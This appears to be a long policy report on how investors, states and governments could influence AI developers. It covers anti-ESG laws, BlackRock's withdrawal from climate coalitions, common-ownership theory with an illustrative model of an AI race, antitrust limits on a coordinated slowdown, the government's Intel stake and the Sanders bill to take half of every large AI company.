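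The law probably did not require the withdrawal. Its divestment rules cover securities that a financial company has issued, such as BlackRock's own shares, and its contract rules apply only to contracts signed after it took effect. Texas PSF (2024) announced the withdrawal as a step "in addition to" complying with the law. S&P Global reported that the fund's chairman, Tom Maynard, said companies pushing "anti-Texas policies and woke indoctrination" had no place in Texas education. Florida law would prohibit withdrawing money for a reason like that.

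BlackRock replied in *A $250 Million Decision* (2024) that Kinsey had put short-term politics ahead of his fiduciary duty. InvestmentNews' *BlackRock will lose management of $8.5B Texas fund assets* (2024) reports that even Terrence Keeley, a former BlackRock executive who criticizes ESG strategies, called the withdrawal a huge step backwards.

Republican-led states had withdrawn more than $13 billion from BlackRock by 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas education fund pulls $8.5 billion from BlackRock* (2024). This was little more than 0.1 percent of the about $10 trillion BlackRock managed. The company may have worried more about losing other clients.

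BlackRock left Net Zero Asset Managers, a climate coalition, in January 2025. It had already limited its role in Climate Action 100+ to its international arm. Texas took BlackRock off its divestment list in June 2025. Comptroller Glenn Hegar called this a "meaningful victory" and said the state had always hoped listed companies would take steps to get off the list, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas allows state agency investment in BlackRock after firm steps away from climate initiatives* (2025).

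BlackRock's votes had changed much earlier. The table uses its own count of the environmental and social shareholder proposals it supported worldwide.

| Year to June | Share supported | Texas at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 47% | Legislature passes Senate Bill 13 |
| 2022 | 22% | Law in force, but no list yet |
| 2023 | 7% | Comptroller lists BlackRock in August 2022 |
| 2024 | 4% | School fund withdraws $8.5 billion |

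More than half of the fall came before Texas listed BlackRock. The law may have worried the company in advance, but BlackRock's own explanation in 2022 was that proposals had become too prescriptive. This is plausible because in November 2021 the SEC's staff made it harder for companies to exclude environmental and social proposals, so more weak ones probably reached the ballot.

Support for sustainability proposals also fell among shareholders with less to fear from Texas. Norway's fund, which has no Texas clients to lose, backed a smaller share of them in 2025 than in 2024, though it had its own reasons to avoid a quarrel with American politicians.

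The 2026 results suggest that weak proposals were part of the reason support had been low. According to Mishra, the number of environmental and social proposals on US ballots fell from 389 in the first half of 2024 to 162 in the first half of 2026. Average support for climate proposals rose from 12.1 percent in 2025 to 18.2 percent in 2026, although political pressure on investors had hardly eased. This evidence is only suggestive, because companies' exclusions also changed which proposals came to a vote.

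State laws probably had more effect on membership of climate coalitions, since Texas had said firms could get off its list by leaving such groups. But the laws weren't the only reason firms left, either. Vanguard left Net Zero Asset Managers in December 2022, and State Street and JPMorgan's asset management arm left Climate Action 100+ in February 2024, though none of the three had been on the original Texas list. Climate Action 100+ was about to ask more of its members, and Republicans in Congress were investigating climate coalitions. In late 2024, Texas and other states also sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street over their coal holdings.

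If investors formed a similar coalition on AI, its large asset managers might be the first to leave, because they gain little from membership and could keep a state's business by resigning.

### What the laws cost Texas cities

The policy made borrowing more expensive for Texas cities. A city usually sells its bonds to a bank, called an underwriter, which resells them to investors. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) reports that five of the largest underwriters, which had handled about 35 percent of the debt, left the state after it passed Senate Bill 13 and a similar law protecting gun companies.

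Garrett and Ivanov compared cities and other public borrowers that had relied on these banks with those that had not, before and after the laws took effect. Borrowing costs rose an average of 0.41 percentage points for borrowers that lost their banks, according to Quartz's *Texas anti-ESG stance is costing municipalities millions*. With fewer banks competing, borrowers were also more likely to negotiate a price with one bank instead of holding an auction.

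Knowledge at Wharton's *Texas Fought Against ESG. Here's What It Cost* reported that Texas borrowers issued $32 billion in bonds during the laws' first eight months and will pay an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest on them. The extra interest, paid over the life of the bonds, equals 0.9 to 1.7 percent of the amount borrowed.

Hegar called such studies "erroneous and fundamentally flawed" because a bond's cost depends on its size, its credit quality, general interest rates and other factors, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Texas and Oklahoma Anti-ESG Laws Defended Amid Attacks* (2024). He is right that a simple comparison over time would prove little. But rising interest rates affected both groups of borrowers, so they don't easily explain why costs rose more for one group. A better objection is that eight months is a short period, and other banks may since have replaced the five.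 The estimate also can't separate the effects of the energy law from those of the gun law.

Hegar also pointed out that taxes on oil and gas production brought Texas more than $9 billion in fiscal 2023. That revenue is an argument for the law only if the law protected some of it, and he gave no estimate of how much.

### The case for the laws

Defenders of these laws argue that a pension fund holds money for people who had no choice about joining and who disagree about politics, so trustees who want to promote a cause should use their own money. In their view, a teacher who opposes climate regulation shouldn't have to pay for a campaign in favor of it. The same argument would apply to a teacher who thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated.

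Supporters of these laws argue that investors should not impose a policy that legislators have rejected. If Congress refuses to require AI audits, and a few large funds then force companies to accept them, voters cannot reverse the funds' decision at an election. Most Americans have no say over who runs BlackRock, and Texans cannot vote for New York's comptroller.

Ho adds that a state may choose whom it does business with, as it does when it refuses to fund discrimination. The Liberty Justice Center, which filed a brief supporting Texas, argues that companies have no right to government subsidies for their activism, according to 660 AM The Answer's *Brief urges Fifth Circuit to reject Texas ESG ruling*.

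The first argument is a good defense of Florida's law but a poor one of Texas's. Senate Bill 13 uses pension money to support the state's oil industry, which is itself a policy goal, and it stops retirees from suing if they lose money as a result. In 2024, an Oklahoma judge blocked a similar law after a retiree sued, because the state constitution reserves pension money for members' benefit. Florida isn't fully consistent either, because House Bill 3 makes exceptions for earlier laws that tell the state fund to avoid companies that boycott Israel or have links to countries such as Cuba, Iran and Sudan.

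The second argument is stronger, because elected legislators made those choices openly. Senate Bill 13 passed the Texas Senate 28 to 3 and the House 121 to 26, with many Democrats voting for it. But the argument has limited force against a vote for an AI audit, because shareholders who ask their own company for information are not making a rule for anyone else, and Congress has not forbidden audits by failing to require them. The argument has more force against a coalition of funds that tries to impose a pause on the whole industry.

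### New York's recommendation to drop BlackRock

Democrats have also threatened to withdraw public money from asset managers. On 26 November 2025, shortly before he left office, New York City Comptroller Brad Lander recommended that the city's pension funds withdraw about $42 billion from BlackRock because its approach to climate change fell short of their standards. That was roughly five times what the Texas school fund withdrew.

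Kathryn Wylde, who led a business group of which BlackRock is a key member, called the recommendation "political theater" in *Statement from Kathryn Wylde* (2025). She also cited BlackRock's contribution to the city's economy and tax revenue, much as Hegar had cited oil and gas taxes. The recommendation did not move any money, because the funds' trustees make that decision.

Lander could argue that he was protecting members from a financial risk, while Maynard's complaint about "woke indoctrination" had no obvious connection to returns. That difference matters legally, but both threats give an asset manager a reason to say and do as little as possible. A manager with clients in both states would probably respond to a dispute over AI by letting each client choose how to vote its own shares.

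### Whether AI would divide the parties

The six state officials who wrote to Anthropic before its listing were all Democrats, and so is Mark Levine. If they remain the only officials who use public funds this way, Republicans will have good reason to see AI safety as another ESG campaign.

Shareholder proposals on AI don't follow party lines as neatly. A conservative group filed the training-data proposals at Meta and Alphabet, and a conservative investment firm filed the one on Alphabet's water use. Mishra puts average support for proposals from opponents of ESG at about 1.6 percent. The training-data proposals received at least six times that support, even with the founders voting against them. Many investors who normally reject conservative proposals must therefore have voted for them.

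Republican officials disagree about how to regulate AI. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. But in July 2025, the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Republican Senator Josh Hawley later joined a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, in proposing that the federal government test advanced AI systems before release. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis called for new limits on AI and data centers. As governor, he is also one of the three trustees who oversee how the state pension fund votes.

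A Republican can support Hawley's bill and still object when a pension fund asks for the same tests, because they oppose using retirement money for policy. The wording of a request therefore matters. Florida's trustees could consider a proposal for an audit that protects the value of their shares, and a conservative group could file it. They would have much more trouble supporting a pause for the sake of humanity.

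The chance to win Republican support on AI may not last. Climate policy once had more Republican support, and John McCain promised to cap greenhouse gas emissions when he ran for president in 2008. Democratic officials who want Republican allies on AI could start by voting for the next well-drafted AI proposal from a conservative group.

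## The BlackRock coal lawsuit and common ownership of AI rivals

In November 2024, Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming that the three index fund managers had used their shares in competing coal companies to cut coal production. The lawsuit draws on the economic theory of common ownership, which predicts that rival companies compete less hard when the same investors own shares in them. If the theory applies to AI developers, shared owners might slow an AI race, but investors who jointly ask the developers to slow down could break antitrust law.

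### How shared owners could weaken competition

The common-ownership theory concerns only the profits of direct rivals, whereas the universal-owner argument covers harm to an investor's whole portfolio. Suppose a fund owns equal stakes in two airlines. If one cuts fares to take customers from the other, the fund gains on one holding and loses on the other, and both airlines may end up charging less. The fund would have earned more if neither had cut fares.

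Economists express this with a weight, λ, that a company's managers give to a rival's profit. The managers maximize:

own profit + λ × rival's profit

At λ = 0, the companies compete as usual. At λ = 1, they behave like a single merged company. Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop set out the standard way to calculate the weight in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000). For company i and its rival j:

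λ = Σ (γᵢₖ × βⱼₖ) ÷ Σ (γᵢₖ × βᵢₖ)

Each sum covers all of company i's shareholders. Shareholder k has a share γᵢₖ of the control over company i, a share βᵢₖ of company i's profits, and a share βⱼₖ of the profits of its rival, company j.

Suppose three index managers each own 7 percent of companies A and B. Another investor owns 12 percent of A and none of B, and thousands of small investors own the rest. If each shareholder's control matches its stake, the numerator for A is 3 × 0.07 × 0.07, or 0.0147. The denominator adds 0.12 × 0.12 for the other large investor, for a total of 0.0291, so λ is about 0.5. A's executives would value a dollar of B's profit at about 50 cents of A's own, although the index managers together own only 21 percent of A.

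The small investors hardly count because the formula multiplies one tiny number by another. This may be reasonable if they rarely vote, but it also lets modest holdings produce a large λ. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson calculated in *Common Ownership in America* (2021) that the average weight among S&P 500 companies rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to about 0.7 in 2017.

In theory, common ownership can weaken competition even if investors never tell managers to compete less. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz found in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023) that executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance where rivals share more owners. An executive paid this way gains less from beating a competitor.

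### The dispute over airline fares

The best-known test is *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, which studies fares on US domestic routes from 2001 to 2014. Different airlines serve different routes, so the overlap among their owners varies by route and changes over time. The paper compares changes in this overlap with changes in fares, after allowing for lasting differences between routes and for trends that affected all of them.

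The researchers estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Investors might buy airline shares because they expect fares to rise, so the researchers also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another asset manager. BlackRock had no reason to base that purchase on conditions at particular airports, but the purchase increased the overlap in airline ownership more on some routes than on others. Fares rose more where the overlap was due to increase most.

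In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reject the result. The overlap measure depends on airlines' market shares as well as their ownership, and market shares can change for the same reasons that fares do. When Dennis and his coauthors separated the two, they found that the link with fares came from market shares, not ownership. They also questioned how the original study treated bankrupt airlines, whose shareholders had little control. Azar and his coauthors published a reply defending their findings.

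Other studies add to the doubt. Pauline Kennedy and colleagues, in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2017), used other measures of the airlines' incentives and found no evidence of higher fares. Backus and coauthors tested the theory on breakfast cereal and found that prices were more consistent with each company pursuing only its own profit. So shared owners may well have a reason to want less competition, but it is far from clear that managers act on it.

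Evidence on speed and innovation matters more for AI than evidence on prices. Melissa Newham, Jo Seldeslachts and Albert Banal-Estañol found in *Common Ownership and Market Entry* (2018) that generic drug makers were less likely to enter a market when they shared more owners with the company selling the original drug. But Antón and his coauthors argue in *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?* that shared owners can increase innovation when companies learn a lot from each other's research. AI developers take customers from each other but also copy each other's methods, so the theory doesn't settle whether common ownership would slow them down.

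### An illustrative AI race

The model below assumes that the race is mainly a fight over customers. It is illustrative, and its numbers do not describe real companies.

Two labs choose speeds s₁ and s₂. They compete for a prize worth V, and each lab's share of it equals its share of their combined speed. Going faster costs a lab c per unit of speed. It also raises the risk of an accident, which costs each lab d for every unit of speed at either lab. Lab i therefore earns:

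V × sᵢ ÷ (s₁ + s₂) − c × sᵢ − d × (s₁ + s₂)

Its managers add λ times the other lab's earnings to their own. Lab 1 stops accelerating when the gain from a little more speed equals the cost:

V × (1 − λ) × s₂ ÷ (s₁ + s₂)² = c + d × (1 + λ)

The left side is smaller when λ is higher because whatever lab 1 wins comes from lab 2, and the shared owners lose part of it there. The right side is larger because the managers also count some of the accident cost at lab 2. If the labs are identical, both choose the speed:

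s = V × (1 − λ) ÷ [4 × (c + d × (1 + λ))]

With V = 100 and c = d = 1, each lab's speed falls from 12.5 to 5 as λ rises from 0 to 0.5. The table also includes cases where only one lab has such managers, or where a third lab has separate owners.

| Labs and owners | Speeds | Combined speed | Fall in combined speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs, separate owners | 12.5 and 12.5 | 25 | |
| Two labs, λ = 0.5 at both | 5 and 5 | 10 | 60% |
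| Two labs, λ = 0.5 at one and 0 at the other | 4.1 and 10.2 | 14.3 | 43% |
| Three labs, separate owners | 11.1 each | 33.3 | |
| Three labs, λ = 0.5 between two of them | 6.25, 6.25 and 12.5 | 25 | 25% |

Common ownership slows the race much less when one rival has different owners. With three labs, the two that share owners slow down, but the third speeds up from 11.1 to 12.5 and its share of the prize rises from a third to a half. If that lab were also the least careful, the risk of an accident might hardly fall.

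In the model, common ownership slows the race mainly by making the labs less eager to beat each other, rather than more concerned about accidents. This is the effect antitrust law exists to prevent. If the managers at both labs cared about the rival's share of the prize but ignored its accident losses, each lab's speed would fall from 12.5 to 6.25. If they cared about the rival's accident losses but not its share of the prize, speed would fall only to 10.

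The model also assumes that speed benefits only the winner. But customers would lose something if better AI models arrived later or cost more. Index funds own shares in many of those customers, so they might want a faster race than the model suggests.

### Why λ is probably near zero at the leading labs

If the investor with 12 percent of company A were instead a founder whose special shares carry 60 percent of the votes, each index manager's share of control would drop from 7 percent to about 3 percent, and λ from 0.5 to 0.08. Even 0.08 is probably too high, because a founder with a majority can ignore everyone else. If he has full control and owns nothing in the rival, λ is zero.

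Founders, a trust or a nonprofit control Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, so common ownership restrains competition least at the companies that lead the race. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling owner, so the formula could give them a high λ toward each other, but that would have little effect on the other five.

Private companies can also share an owner. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor, has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It would lose money if the three companies ruined each other in a race, but it doesn't control any of them.

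Stakes that companies hold in one another matter even if a company's own shareholders have no influence. Microsoft earns about 27 cents of each dollar that OpenAI makes for its owners, which gives it a λ of 0.27 toward OpenAI. In the two-lab model, Microsoft would slow from 12.5 to 7.7. OpenAI, which owns none of Microsoft, would slow only to 11.9.

These stakes are large. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, and Amazon's investment in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. But the model leaves out the money and computing power that such investors give the labs. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have probably sped up the race more by funding it than they have slowed it by sharing in a rival's profits.

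There is little research on common ownership among AI developers, and there appears to be no published estimate of λ for them. The closest official study is a January 2025 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report on Microsoft, Amazon and Google's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff found that the investors had obtained some consultation and control rights, and warned that access to sensitive information could give them an advantage over others. They did not study whether the investments affected how quickly companies released models.

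### Texas v. BlackRock

The coal case alleges more active influence than the theory requires. The states allege that the managers bought large stakes in competing coal producers, joined climate coalitions, and then pressed the producers to mine less. The states say the three managers together owned about 30 percent of Peabody Energy and 34 percent of Arch Resources. In *Attorney General Paxton Secures Historic, Industry-Changing Agreement with Vanguard*, the Texas Attorney General's Office says a "BlackRock-led cartel" raised electricity prices and earned massive profits for its members.

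The states rely on two main federal laws. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying shares when the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. Section 7 exempts shares held solely for investment, unless the investor uses them to reduce competition.

At a hearing in June 2025, the managers argued that they had not tried to influence the coal companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, Vanguard Fight High-Stakes Texas Collusion Case* (2025). Their lawyer called the claims unprecedented.

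On 1 August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case proceed. He dismissed three of the 21 counts, Legal Newsline reported. He thought the states had enough circumstantial evidence to suggest that the managers "agreed to collectively pressure coal companies" to cut output, as quoted by Private Banker International. The exemption for investment did not protect the managers at this stage, as Arnold & Porter's *Institutional Investors Beware* (2025) explains.

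The ruling is most worrying for other investors because of the conduct that supported the claim of coordination. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) lists joining climate initiatives, making similar public commitments, talking to coal companies' management, and voting the same way on disclosure. Each is an ordinary part of stewardship, but the states' case depends on treating them together as signs of a plan to cut output.

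The judge had to assume that the states' allegations were true, as ESG Dive noted, so his ruling did not decide whether the managers caused any fall in production. A trial would have to consider that American demand for coal had been falling for years as power companies switched to gas and renewables. It would also have to consider that the managers' funds own shares in utilities that buy coal, and that those shares could lose value when coal becomes more expensive.

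Vanguard settled on 26 February 2026. According to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026), it agreed to:

- pay the states $29.5 million
- not use its shares to direct companies' business strategies
- not threaten to sell shares to influence a company
- not nominate directors or file shareholder proposals
- offer a choice of voting policies to investors in funds with at least half of its US equity fund assets
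- give the states documents and witnesses for their case against the other two

The settlement is weak evidence that the claims were true. Vanguard admitted no wrongdoing and wanted to avoid legal fees that could have reached tens of millions of dollars, according to the press report reposted in Instapundit's *DON’T MESS WITH TEXAS*. The settlement payment is trivial for a firm that manages $12 trillion, but the promises rule out several of the usual ways to escalate a dispute with a company. They bind only Vanguard, which can apparently still vote for other shareholders' proposals, including any on AI.

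BlackRock and State Street kept fighting the suit, and in May they argued that the chain from their investments to household electricity bills ran through "multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (Perera, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed* (Jarvis, 2026) reported on 2 November that a judge had narrowed the case but kept claims by Iowa and Nebraska on behalf of their electricity consumers. No court has yet decided whether the managers broke the law.

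### The law on a coordinated slowdown

Any AI company may slow down on its own, but an agreement among rivals to slow down together can violate antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat a "naked" agreement to limit output as illegal per se, without asking whether it did any good. If a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, they apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. An agreement to "collectively slow capability development" risks being treated as illegal per se. A joint safety research project in which each lab sets its own release dates is much more likely to be judged under the rule of reason.

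A safety motive may not be a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A lab that says competition makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

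European law can also apply to agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, a case Loupia (2026) recalls in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. That agreement made cars dirtier, while an AI slowdown would aim to reduce harm, but both restrict how fast rivals improve their products.

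Dario Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed. He said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He compared this to cooperation among airlines. Both men could be right, because talks about safety and an agreement on the pace of development raise different legal questions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

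Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in Washington that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thinks they want to keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint.

The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, offered a meeting to any leading lab with a concern, but said in September that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He was considering updating the official 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, which covers technical facts such as signs of an attack. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that guidance as a useful template for sharing AI models' vulnerabilities, but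 says it doesn't resolve whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the same division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work.

Companies have little else to guide them. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have been working on a replacement. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted new guidance. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

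A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. Lawmakers had reportedly added it to the annual defense bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. As described, the bill would protect sharing warnings but not agreeing to slow AI development.

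Private lawsuits are a separate risk, because officials can promise only that they themselves will not sue. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) over an alleged agreement to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Sam Altman's response as acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

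The court may dismiss the complaint. Companies can publicly agree that a slowdown would be good without promising to carry one out, and they can react to the same danger in the same way without making a deal. But if the court lets the case proceed, the companies will have to hand over private messages, which could contain better evidence of a deal than their speeches.

### What funds may ask for together

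A fund that writes to one developer on its own faces little risk under Section 1, because that law requires an agreement. The risk grows when several funds agree on a request, or when one fund relays promises between rivals. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the retailer had persuaded toy makers one by one to restrict sales to warehouse clubs, assuring each that the others would do the same. A fund that told Microsoft that Google would delay a model if Microsoft did the same could be in a similar position.

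No court has decided a case about investors and AI, so the ratings here are rough judgments based on the law for other industries.

| Request that several funds make together | Why it matters for competition | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety tests and incidents | Each developer still decides what to release and when | Low |
| Accept an outside evaluator | May cost money or time, but sets no common limit | Low |
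| Share technical warnings with other labs | Resembles the sharing of cyberattack data | Low, if commercial plans stay out |
| Pass a common safety standard before release | Could delay products or keep out smaller rivals | Moderate |
| Delay the next model by six months, or cap computing power | Limits output or innovation directly | High |

The moderate case depends on who writes the standard and how. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety body with their own voters to keep out plastic conduit. The Supreme Court let the plastic maker's claim stand. A standard the largest labs write for themselves would raise the same suspicion, especially if a small lab couldn't afford the tests. Open meetings and independent technical experts would help.

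A universal owner gains much more if every lab slows down than if only one does, so asking all of them to slow down would help its portfolio most, but it is also the request most likely to be illegal. Safety standards avoid part of this problem because they let a lab move as fast as it can while meeting them.

If a fund's emails show that it chose a safety test because every lab would need a year to pass it, a court could treat the test as a disguised delay. The coal case also suggests that even votes for disclosure can become evidence if the investors' declared goal is to cut output. A coalition on AI should therefore describe the precaution it wants and let each lab decide how long to spend on it. Each fund should decide independently how to vote and record its reasons.

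Small funds have reason to be careful because antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each member of an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole amount. If an agreement cost customers $1 billion, a single pension fund could owe up to $3 billion, less whatever the others had paid to settle.

A state pension fund might claim antitrust immunity as part of the state. But the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Phoebe Putney* (2013) that a public body below the state level is immune only if it acts under a clear state policy to displace competition. A law that only requires trustees to invest and vote prudently would probably not be enough.

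Funds that want the whole industry to slow down would be safer lobbying for a law that requires it. Under a doctrine dating from *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would restrain competition. Investors and AI developers could therefore jointly ask Congress for a mandatory delay that would probably be illegal if they arranged it among themselves.

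## The Intel stake and the Sanders bill

In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of Intel, the American chipmaker, and promised to vote as Intel's board recommends. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed that the government take 50 percent of every large AI company and let a public commission vote the shares. The Intel deal protects the board from the government's votes but not from its other powers. Under the Sanders bill, the commission could stop a dangerous release, but the bill relies on a president and Congress not to misuse that power.

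### The terms of the Intel deal

Intel had won federal grants to build chip factories, mostly under the CHIPS Act of 2022, and had received $2.2 billion of them. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion more, and Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares in return:

- 274.6 million shares for $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants
- 158.7 million shares, held in escrow until the money arrives, for $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for national security
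- warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, usable within five years and only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes the chips

The Commerce Department, which holds the shares, could not sell any for the first year and can now sell only through broad offerings. Intel announced that the department has no board seat and no right to inside information.

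The department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against everything the board doesn't recommend, unless that would break the law. It can vote as it likes on whether Intel should violate the agreement, on whether Intel should end or seriously damage its relationship with the government, and on anything that would seriously impair its ability to meet its obligations under the agreement.

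A proposal for a safety report would normally fall outside these exceptions, so the government would have to oppose it if the board did. A proposal that Intel stop making chips for the military might fall within the second exception, but the government would presumably oppose it anyway.

### What has happened since

Shareholders voted on three shareholder proposals at Intel's May 2026 meeting, and the board opposed all three, according to Quartr's *Intel (INTC) Proxy filing summary*. The vote counts in the table come from Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026). The last column assumes that the government voted all 433.3 million shares against each proposal, which slightly overstates the government's effect if the shares in escrow were not voted.

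| Proposal | Reported support | Support without the government |
|---|---|---|
| Report on Intel's exposure to China | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Report on human rights due diligence | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| Permanent separation of chair and chief executive | 11.8% | 13.6% |

The government's votes did not decide any of these results, but they would matter in a close contest. At the May turnout, a proposal that the board opposed would need about 58 percent of the other votes to pass.

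President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Nine months later, the agreement required the government to vote for Tan as a director and against a report on Intel's exposure to China.

The stake has been profitable so far. Its value peaked at $61.7 billion in June and had fallen to $27.1 billion by 1 December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). Intel has issued more shares since the deal, so the government now owns closer to 8 percent of the company. The new shares include about 242 million issued in August at $95 each, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Intel Corp — Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

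An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, has sued the board and the Commerce Department. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) relays WIRED's account of the court papers. A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary the directors received, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but said rejection would have consequences he could not predict. The minutes record that the economic terms were not attractive to Intel in their current form. The directors approved the deal two days later.

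Paisner calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers answer that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of grants. The Commerce Department says the CHIPS Act allowed the transaction. A federal judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

Whatever the court decides, the government put this pressure on Intel before it owned any shares. It controlled the grants, and Shapiro told the company to consider how the administration could help it with customers. A promise to vote with the board doesn't limit that kind of power. Intel had warned investors that the government has "substantial additional powers" over the laws that affect the company's business, and that the shareholding would reduce other shareholders' influence.

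### What the Sanders bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI services. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Hardware includes chips, so the bill would cover Nvidia and probably Intel, as well as the AI developers.

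The bill would work in this order:

1. Companies with other businesses must separate them from their AI business within 90 days.
2. Each AI company issues new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury holds half of every class. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100.
3. The shares go into a sovereign wealth fund, and a seven-member commission votes them.
4. Congress may spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year on payments to the public and on needs such as health care and housing.

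The separation rule might affect the AI race more than the commission's votes would. It bars any entity engaged in another business from holding an AI company. Under a literal reading, Microsoft would have to give up its stake in OpenAI, and Google could no longer fund AI research with search advertising revenue.

The president would choose the commissioners from lists, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would write the lists for the chair, the labor representative, the AI expert and the representative of public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would write the lists for the vice-chair, the privacy expert and the member with experience running a large fund. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

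These rules protect the commission less than they seem to. If one party held the White House and both chambers of Congress, its leaders would write all seven lists, and four votes are enough to control the commission. The courts may also not enforce the limit on removing members. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of several commissions with similar protection while their lawsuits continued.

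**The voting standard.** The commission must promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank them. Commissioners could cite public safety to justify delaying a model, or worker welfare to justify releasing it to protect jobs at the company, so the standard would rule out very little.

**Board seats.** The commission would have to elect as many directors as its shares allow. Those directors could promote the five goals even when doing so hurt the company, and nobody could sue them for it. This protection would let them put safety ahead of profit, but it would also make it hard to challenge a director who used safety as a pretext.

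In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each board. The bill could give it much more. Some shareholders don't vote in an ordinary election, so a holder of half the shares usually casts more than half the votes. If the other shareholders voted at the rate Meta's did in 2026, the commission would cast about 53 percent of the votes and could probably fill every seat.

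The Sanders bill would also end founders' control. If Meta's separated AI business kept the company's current share classes, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 61 to 30 percent. At Anthropic, the commission would receive half of the share class that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors, and the bill doesn't explain what happens if the commission and the trust disagree.

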